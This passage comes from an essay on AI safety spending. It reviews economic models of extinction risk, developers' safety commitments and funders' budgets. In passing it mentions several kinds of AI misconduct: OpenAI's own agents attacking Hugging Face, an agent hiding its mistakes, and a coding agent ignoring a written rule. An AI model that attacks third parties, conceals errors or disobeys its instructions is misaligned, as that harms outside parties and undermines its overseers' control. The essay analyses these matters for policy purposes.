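The last two columns meet at 15.8%, the paper's baseline result. The result falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as today's population.

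The slides Jones presented at a conference in July 2025 use the same five numbers as the paper and differ only in the rough minimum he calculates before the full model. In the paper, he multiplies an effectiveness of 0.01 by a 1% risk and by 180. In the slides, he assumes that spending is ten times more effective (0.1) and the risk ten times smaller (0.1%), so the result is still 1.8%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The risk varied from 0 to 2%, for example, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs, zero in 33.1%, and in between in the rest. Zero was best when the risk was tiny or money could do little to reduce it, so even the first dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar of harm. In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1% "is optimal"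 in most scenarios. By March he had softened this to "can be justified".

### Ten years of spending against one year of cost

The 15.8% figure fails a simple cost-benefit check. At consumption of $56,000 per person a year, giving up 15.8% for ten years costs each person about $88,000 and lowers their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. That is about $27 million per life saved, but the model values a life at no more than $10 million.

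The cause appears to be a mismatch of time units. The equation counts ten years of the spending's effect, which is the source of the ten in 6.93, but only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of cost divides the 4.23 by ten, so the first dollar saves 42 cents and the best spending at a 1% risk is zero. The best spending would also be zero in most of Jones's simulated cases, since none has a risk above 2%.

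With Jones's other numbers unchanged and all ten years of cost included, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. A risk of about 2.6% justifies spending 1% of GDP, a 5% risk justifies 8.3%, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Readers who accept those estimates can still accept his conclusion that society should spend at least 1% of GDP, but anyone who puts the risk at 1% needs a better argument for that spending or cheaper ways to reduce the risk.

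Counting the lives of people in other countries would also strengthen the case for spending. The model compares a group's spending only with the value of its own members' lives. If American spending alone reduced risk by the same amount for all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, the cost per life would fall from $27 million to a little over $1 million. That would be well worth it by the standards of US road safety, though most of the people protected wouldn't be paying.

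Jones's opening estimate doesn't have the mismatch. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which he spreads over two decades to get about 5% of income a year. But this estimate is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do.

### Paying to remove the risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar-sounding figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid risks of 1%.

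The result involves two risks. One is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it takes control of the economy. The other is a 1% chance that it seems safe at first, can't be corrected, and kills everyone 50 years later. Society pays every year forever for a guarantee against both, while Jones's spending stops after ten years.

The size of the payment depends mostly on how rich the future would be. Growiec and Prettner consider economies growing by 5% to 40% a year once AI does all the work, and test several discount rates (how much less people care about the future than the present). In their results, the payment ranges from about 12% of consumption to more than 98%. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the payment is about 25%.

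These figures all assume that each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, however rich people already are. If each doubling is worth less than the last, as most studies of individual behavior suggest, the future boom is worth much less and survival matters more in comparison. Under their preferred assumptions, society should not build such an AI unless the immediate risk is below 0.28%. They recommend treating this result with caution, since economists have little experience of applying an individual's attitude to risk to the survival of a species.

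The two papers' estimates are closer than their headline results suggest. Jones values removing his entire 1% risk at 1.2 years of GDP, or 12% a year for ten years, about the same as the lowest payment that Growiec and Prettner report. But this is the most that a perfect remedy would be worth. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", and current spending is certainly tiny beside 10% of consumption. Setting a budget, though, also requires knowing how much risk the money would remove.

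### Whether the money would do any good

Nobody knows how effectively safety spending reduces risk. Jones marks this as the incomplete part of his argument, and on his closing slide he asks what evidence there is on it. The best budget depends heavily on the effectiveness assumed. Even in the published version, it drops from 15.8% of GDP to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove a fifth of the removable risk rather than half, and to zero if it would remove a tenth. This uncertainty is a poor reason to spend nothing, because some spending would reduce it. An early budget could pay for several kinds of safety work and for measuring which of them lower the rate of failures. The funder could then expand whatever worked.

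There may also be too few safety researchers to spend the money on. Jones puts US GDP at $85,000 per person, so 1% is $850 per person, or nearly $300 billion a year in total. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022, which would have meant more than $700 million for each of them. The field has grown since, but a sudden, large increase in funding would mostly raise salaries and encourage people to relabel capability research as safety.

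This objection is stronger against hiring researchers quickly than against other ways of spending. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was largely business they didn't do, and forgoing it took no special expertise. Delaying a risky deployment also costs money, but a company can do it right away without special expertise.

Finally, the same money might save more lives elsewhere. Charities that hand out malaria nets can save a life for several thousand dollars, while US agencies will pay about $10 million to save one. This is a serious objection for a foundation that can give to either cause, because AI safety would have to do more good per dollar than the nets. It matters less for a government that already pays millions per life for safer roads and cleaner air, because money taken from AI safety would probably not go to malaria nets. Comparisons of cost per life also usually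 leave out the later generations that extinction would prevent from being born, and how much weight those people deserve is a moral question.

### Simple ratios

Because these calculations depend so heavily on guesses, some people prefer a fixed share. In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that safety deserved funding comparable to that for capabilities and was getting far less, but they didn't derive the third from an estimate of losses. Growiec and Prettner repeat their figure that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety.

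People can use a ratio without first agreeing on the chance of extinction, and safety effort grows automatically as capability investment grows. When actual spending is a few percent, a one-third target also moves it in the right direction, even if the best figure is 15% or 50%. But no single ratio can be right for every system. In Choi's formula, defense makes up a third of defense and deployment combined only when λθ is 2.25. The share should be half when λθ is 4 and zero when λθ is 1. A ratio also encourages relabeling other work as safety, and different proposals measure the share against different totals. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20%, for instance, was a share of the computing power it had secured by then.

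Other people take their ratios from nuclear power because it too can do severe and lasting harm to people who never agreed to the risk. The comparison supports spending a lot, but it's a weak basis for a percentage. Nuclear regulators don't normally tell a plant what share of its budget to spend on safety. The US regulator has used a goal of less than one accident that damages the reactor core in 10,000 years of operation, and owners pay whatever it takes to meet the safety requirements. The resulting share depends on the reactor's design, and it is a share of construction and operating costs, whereas the one-third proposal concerns research. It would be more useful to borrow the method of setting a tolerable failure rate first, as machine builders do for a gate switch, and then working out the cost. AI developers can already do this for some failures, such as an agent deleting a database,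 but nobody can yet estimate the chance of extinction well enough to show that a system meets a target.

A developer can work out the minimum expected loss that a safety-spending ratio implies. Suppose it spends $3 billion a year on AI research and agrees to put a third of that, $1 billion, into safety. Under Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, $1 billion can be optimal only if the expected loss is at least $2.7 billion a year. If the developer's own expected loss is $100 million, at least $2.6 billion must be harm to other people. Anyone proposing the ratio should be able to say roughly what that harm is, and a developer that rejects the ratio should be able to say why it expects less harm.

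## Funding safety work inside a developer

A developer that has agreed on a safety budget still has to keep other teams from using it up. Teams that train the next model or serve customers want the same chips and engineers, and their work usually brings in money sooner. The developer can protect safety work by reserving compute for it, assigning staff to it full time, or refusing to train or release a model until certain safeguards are ready. These commitments are largely internal, so the developer can usually reverse them.

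### How a developer can tie its own hands

Reserved compute is hardest to take back when the company has named the total, set dates for handing over the chips, and let the safety team decide what to run on them. A manager who wants the chips for something else has to break a promise that colleagues can check. Outsiders can also check part of that promise. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or answering customers' requests. It is harder to tell whether a research job serves safety or capability, so a company could relabel capability work as safety work without being noticed.

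When compute grows quickly, the size of a pledge to reserve a share of it for safety work depends heavily on which total the share is measured against. Suppose a company reserves an amount equal to 20% of the compute it has today, and its total then doubles every six months. The reserved amount is 5% of the total after one year and less than 0.1% after four. Promising 20% of whatever the company has each month avoids this decline but commits the company to far more compute.

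A dedicated safety team is a binding commitment largely because its members can object to being reassigned, or quit and tell reporters why. Compute alone is a weaker commitment because a company can reassign chips in an afternoon. The team also needs its own compute and a leader who can argue with the heads of other departments. The arrangement fails when managers keep borrowing the team's members for product launches, or when its leaders leave and the company scatters everyone else among other groups, though the headcount may look the same afterwards.

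A developer that sets a safety condition on training or release loses almost nothing until a model fails to meet it, and may then lose months of sales. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is an early example that sorts precautions into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, an ASL-2 model might give instructions for making biological weapons, but unreliably and in no more detail than an internet search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. If a model reached ASL-3 before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

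The policy had a small test in February 2025. Safety staff warned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the nearly finished Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful", according to a Spanish-language report by Infobae. The decision is to his credit, but we can't tell from a delay of about a week how the policy would have fared if the tests had confirmed the staff's fears.

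A condition binds a company most when the company writes it before the model exists, states what result would count as failing, and gives the decision to somebody who isn't responsible for the launch. Companies usually get around a condition by rewording it.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, its name for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years, which was a large commitment at the time. Compute was central to the plan because the team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it.

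The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to the amount of compute it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

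These accounts come largely from people who had left or were unhappy, and OpenAI has never published figures that would confirm or refute them. But the pledge itself was weak because it promised a fixed quantity of compute over four years without specifying how much researchers should get in the first year. OpenAI could therefore provide very little in 2023 and 2024 without clearly breaking its word. The team that was supposed to receive the compute ceased to exist before anyone could have called the pledge broken.

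### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

Anthropic's conditions lasted longer, but the company rewrote them. In its 2023 policy, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know what danger to look for next. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force still didn't define ASL-4 as promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete noted that these were high-level and lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that the company had first promised.

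Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a respectable case for rewriting such policies. He argues that mature methods for managing AI risk could easily take decades, and that companies should meanwhile try out rough commitments and improve them, much as they do with products. He would rather critics ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed, than complain about a lack of rigor.

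I think companies are right to revise their testing methods, which improve with practice. The case for revision is much weaker when a company relaxes a condition just as one of its models is about to fail it, because the condition then can't hold that model back. The date of a revision is therefore worth comparing with the date of the next model.

The largest revision to Anthropic's safety policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But a frontier developer rarely has a significant lead, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has one.

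### Pauses and transfers after the summer of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 led both companies to take steps that their written policies hadn't clearly required. After tracing the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, OpenAI paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks in August, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It paused more training in September, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 over safety concerns raised by its researchers.

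Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that 5% to 10% of compute had moved to safety. That is a large shift if he meant all of OpenAI's compute, but if he meant research compute, and research uses about half of the total, it is only 2.5% to 5% of the total. It is also hard to know how much of the shift will last, because it came during a training pause. A pause frees chips that the company has already paid for, so it gives up unusually little by assigning some to safety researchers, but other teams will want them back when training resumes.

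Anthropic began by moving about 150 product engineers to safety work in August. The next month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and developers also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. This is the argument for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability research to give safety work more time or resources.

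On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.) The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. This second group is about 2% of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September, though that percentage understates how much 100 senior engineers matter to a training run.

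According to Mathur, the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begin replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. Staff also worked on training data and practice tasks to improve alignment. Some of this work serves both budgets, since a cluster that protects a dangerous model from theft also protects Anthropic's trade secrets.

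The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that Anthropic had pushed back full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security weren't good enough by January.

Nobody outside the company decides what "good enough" means. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software developer who has long been critical of Anthropic, objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining begins. The author still believes that something moved, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus. A false statement there carries legal risk, which makes it a better check than a blog post. But securities law doesn't require a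 company to continue a delay, even though it punishes the company for misdescribing one.

Shareholders can't easily end the delay either. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders collectively hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters. This protects them from investors who want a faster launch, but it doesn't give anyone the power to make the founders wait if they no longer want to.

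### What a 14-day wait does

One of the November steps was a new rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, staff can use the model for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may get longer. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

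The rule delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old one would take 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, the delay is seven days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 15 days in the first case and 45 in the second.

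| How much faster research goes with the new model | Progress lost in a 14-day wait | Progress lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 45 days |

The cost rises with the size of the jump, which is good because people need the most time to understand sudden jumps. For now the cost is probably near the top of the table. METR spent weeks inside Anthropic this autumn and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That doubling took a year of new models, so a single model probably contributes much less.

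The exemption may matter more than the delay. For two weeks, Anthropic's best model is available to safety researchers but not to anyone working on capability. Safety teams can use that head start only if they have experiments ready to run, which is another reason to staff them in advance.

The rule could fail in several ways. Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches notes that nobody has promised to log which jobs use the new model or to publish the log. Tech Trenches also compares the rule to the written instructions its author gives his coding agents, one of which twice ignored a rule written in capital letters. Because the 14 days begin after training, the rule would also have to cover unfinished versions of the model, or researchers could get much of the benefit early. An outside evaluator with access to the job records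 could check all of this fairly easily.

Some promises from the same day have no test attached. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic believes it can build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but gave no threshold or timeline. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei never explains how he would find out that he was wrong. A company could make such a promise usable by naming results that would change its mind.

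### What acting alone costs

Anthropic's business depends heavily on new models. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that, according to the company's prospectus, more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) adds the company's warning that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind.

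The filing doesn't give the cost of a six-week delay, but a rough estimate is possible. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% on the second. If revenue kept growing at that rate but everything arrived six weeks late, each later quarter would bring in about 16% less, or about $2.6 billion for a quarter the size of the third. The true cost could easily be lower, because some of the growth comes from selling existing models to more customers. It could also be higher if customers leave for a rival and don't come back.

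None of this would show up right away, because a training run that starts late delays a model that is still months from release. In the meantime, Anthropic had new models to sell. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that the company delayed only what didn't affect current sales. That fairly describes the timing, but Anthropic will be selling the next model in 2027.

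Rivals also had models on sale or close to it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was offering Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5. Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. When thezvi read the prospectus in the autumn, Argon was still being evaluated and OpenAI's next Astra model had not yet appeared. Yeni Safak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months. The six-week delay is roughly a third of that gap. Amodei calls the delay "substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

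Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic lost time with a finished model, which is worth more than the same time before training starts.

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the November announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay. A major index was adding the stock that evening, so funds that track the index had to buy the stock whatever they thought of it.

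Amodei argues that a careful company's competitive disadvantage shrinks as other companies adopt its practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. But a company may copy an inexpensive practice and still be unwilling to give up revenue, and thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic didn't intend to pace the frontier on its own, apart from admitting the evaluators. The November steps went somewhat further than that. A law that slowed every developer would remove most of the disadvantage of slowing down.

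### Whether customers or research should pay

A company can free up compute for safety by using less of it to serve customers or do capability research. Anthropic has moved staff to safety from both areas, taking product engineers in August and people from the training teams by November. In a November 2026 preprint, Gan works out which source of compute is cheaper.

The model covers one developer's progress from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which the developer's compute doubles every six months. Half of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The 5% is an assumption, although Anthropic measured a safety share of about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. In the model, the risk of permanently losing human control over AI grows with every month the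 developer spends at a dangerous level of capability and with every step up to a new level.

Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. At the reference split, where safety gets 5% of compute, half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when staff study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s, so the developer must quadruple its safety compute to double that half. Learning speed relative to the reference is therefore ½ + ½√(s/5%).

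This is what extra safety compute buys if it all comes from customers and the shares stay constant:

| Safety share | Customer share | Services customers lose | Speed of learning | Danger left at month 18, compared with having no safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | None | 1.00 | 21% |
| 10% | 40% | 5.7% | 1.21 | 15% |
| 14.8% | 35.2% | 11.5% | 1.36 | 12% |
| 20% | 30% | 18.4% | 1.50 | 10% |

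(The last column follows from Gan's formulas. Services also depend on the square root of customers' compute, so losing a fifth of it costs customers about a tenth of what they get.)

Doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Each further step costs customers more and removes less danger.

Taking safety compute from customers does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from research slows progress, though by less than the cut. Halving the research share leaves research running at 71% of its former speed. Growing compute makes up some of the lost time, so the developer finishes only 4.1 months late. A slower pace gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous levels arrive, but it also means more months at each level in which something can go wrong. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning outweighs the added risk, and a unit of safety compute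 taken from research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers.

So far this favors taking the compute from research. But a slower developer also finishes later, and customers lose whatever the finished AI would have brought them in the meantime. Their loss depends on how much they can use of the half of the compute that capability research no longer needs at the end. If they can use all of it, their share rises from 45% to 95%, and they lose a lot with each month of delay. Taking the safety compute from customers then removes about 35% more danger than taking it from research, for the same loss of services. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45%, they lose little from delay, and taking the compute from research removes about 32% more danger.

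Taking compute for safety work from customers is as good as taking it from research when customers would end up with 63.5% of the compute. Above that share, taking it from customers does less harm. Below it, some should come from research as well. A company could estimate its own position by asking how many of its training chips would suit customers' requests, and whether enough customers would want them.

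The threshold rises as the developer asks customers to give up more. In the main calculation, customers can lose 11.5% of their services during the 18 months. If that allowed loss triples, the threshold passes 100% and taking compute from research always does less harm than taking it from customers, who already have so little that losing more would hurt them badly.

Which source of safety funding is cheaper also depends on how much research the company does. Gan finds that research becomes the cheaper source once capability research takes 64% of compute, even if customers could use every freed chip. He reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, which would make research the cheaper source there. I'm less sure, because he elsewhere gives the customers' share as at most 27% to 38%. That could leave as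 little as 62% for everything else, which is below the threshold even before subtracting safety and internal use.

Safety knowledge gained in the first month protects the company for all 18 months, while customers' compute becomes more valuable as the models improve. The developer should therefore spend heavily on safety early and give customers more later. Spending the 11.5% budget this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best plan Gan tested that also slowed research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point.

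These risks are assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, which is also a judgment from that example. If the risk starts at 25% and a pause works equally well, the same spending lowers it to 14%. If safety research is much less effective than the model assumes, the extra compute is too. The model also assumes the danger ends once the AI surpasses top experts, and it represents rivals only by a rule that no capability may arrive more than a year late.

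Gan's results do support one of the simpler promises a developer can make, which is to commit to a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research works. Doing so does little harm in most of the cases he tested. The exception is safety work with a large capability spillover. A company doing a lot of this work would speed up its own capability progress with compute set aside for safety, and would need to revise the share as it learned how large the spillover was.

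## Funding safety work through philanthropy and government

A developer that reserves chips and staff for safety will mostly use them on its own models. Some safety work helps everyone, including the developer's rivals, and a single company has little reason to pay for it. Suppose a reliable test for whether an AI agent is hiding its mistakes would cost $30 million to develop, and would save each of five developers $10 million and everyone else $100 million. The test is worth five times its cost, but no developer would spend $30 million to save $10 million. If the five split the bill, each would save more than it spent, but each would save even more by letting the other four pay. Economists call such a test a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they paid, and companies tend to supply too little of such goods.

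Independent testing is a public good, and the people who most need to trust the results work outside the company. A developer can hire testers, but testers who depend on its fees have a reason to be lenient.

Basic research can take years to pay off, and it may help with a different kind of AI from the one its sponsor sells. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that frontier developers are best placed to do alignment research that needs their models and a lot of compute, while independent researchers can look for new directions. That division of labor seems fair, but the independent researchers need outside funding.

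Helping society withstand and repair failures has the fewest natural buyers. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs a program for this at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he points out that large companies can spend heavily on protecting their own computer systems, while other important organizations can't. He compares the work to fire safety, which needed fire departments, building codes and hydrants, though stove makers had little reason to pay for a town's hydrants.

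Donors can also waste money on work that a developer would have done anyway. If a foundation pays to improve the monitor that a company runs on its own agents, the company may cut its own spending on it.

### The main private funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives far more to AI safety work than anybody else. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety and security and to building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Recipients may get this money over several years, as with Epoch AI's three-year, $68 million grant, so yearly payments are probably rising more slowly than commitments.

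The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025, twelve evaluators each estimated how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the decisions among the evaluators, and Tallinn made the final adjustments.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a total of $34.33 million, of which only $6.15 million had been paid out. Another $9.71 million depended on recipients raising matching donations, and the rest was awaiting payment. METR, one of the groups that later investigated the attack on Hugging Face, received an early grant of $120,000 and a matching pledge of $428,000. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the round at about 86%. For 2026, the fund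 expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, some of it for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly funds academic research. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for applicants and donors, lists 27 safety grants from the foundation in 2025, totaling $10 million, and gives a rough guess of $20 million for 2026. The foundation's wider AI program puts more emphasis on useful applications and on speeding up AI.

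The OpenAI Foundation has the widest gap between pledges and payments. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience without setting a time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it gave away $7.6 million in 2024. It gave about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of it to community organizations. In December 2026, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

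Most of the Foundation's programs, including those for medical research and community projects, have little to do with preventing AI failures. In mid-2026, Zaremba's resilience program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. The grants cover engineered pandemics, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, as well as the safety of AI models.

The AI Safety Fund is the closest developers have come to sharing the cost of safety work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, with help from four philanthropic donors. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it has raised a little over $10 million and is now spending what remains on narrow research projects. By comparison, Coefficient Giving committed about 35 times that total in one month.

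| Funder | Who decides | Whose money | Promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Staff; usually two people approve a grant | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife Cari Tuna | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | No total found |
| SFF | Tallinn, advised by evaluators | Tallinn | $34.3 million in 2025; $20–40 million expected in 2026 | $6.7 million when it announced the 2025 grants, including early grants above the final awards |
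| Schmidt Sciences | The foundation, through calls for proposals | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million in 2025; perhaps $20 million in 2026 | No total found |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its board and program heads | Its stake in OpenAI | Over $130 million for resilience; $1 billion approved across all programs | Several hundred million dollars across all programs |
| AI Safety Fund | Frontier Model Forum, since 2025 | Four AI developers and four donors | Over $10 million since 2023 | Over $5 million in the round announced in December 2025 |

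Developers also support outside researchers directly. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a similar program at Anthropic whose fellows receive money, mentoring and compute and usually publish their work.

### Government institutes and their budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science department, is the best-funded public body for testing frontier models. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* reports that AISI got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, so the £240 million presumably covers several years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, plus £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

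AISI's funding doesn't guarantee it access to models, which it tests before release under voluntary agreements with developers. According to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express, AISI disclosed in September 2026 that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A UK minister later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but acknowledged that a country relying on foreign technology can't count on any arrangement being permanent.

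The AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project had £27 million from governments, charities and companies by February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, and other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals.

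ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, launched its Safeguarded AI program in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The program supports attempts to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within stated limits. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on the underlying mathematics, on formal verification (checking a proof by computer) and on fitting such systems into real organizations. These proofs could eventually help prevent failures that nobody can repair, but they are only as reliable as the description of the world they start from.

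The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and develops ways to measure them. Mint puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of AISI's. The EU AI Office enforces European rules for general-purpose AI models. It is part of the European Commission, so its safety spending is hard to separate from the Commission's other spending.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says all three bodies need outside expertise even to carry out their basic duties. In the first half of 2026, it made five grants to improve independent testing and to make the institutions that use the results harder to dismantle. This is a good use of private money because a small grant can make existing legal powers more useful. But private money would be a poor substitute for a public budget if it let governments put off paying for their own testers.

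### Federal AI contracts beside US safety funding

The US government spends far more on using AI than on testing it. In a Brookings Institution study, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had legally committed to pay $7.2 billion under these contracts, which could eventually be worth $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of that potential value.

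The $7.2 billion comes to about $2.9 billion a year, nearly 300 times CAISI's budget. The $91.8 billion is a poor basis for comparison because most of it depends on orders that agencies may never place.

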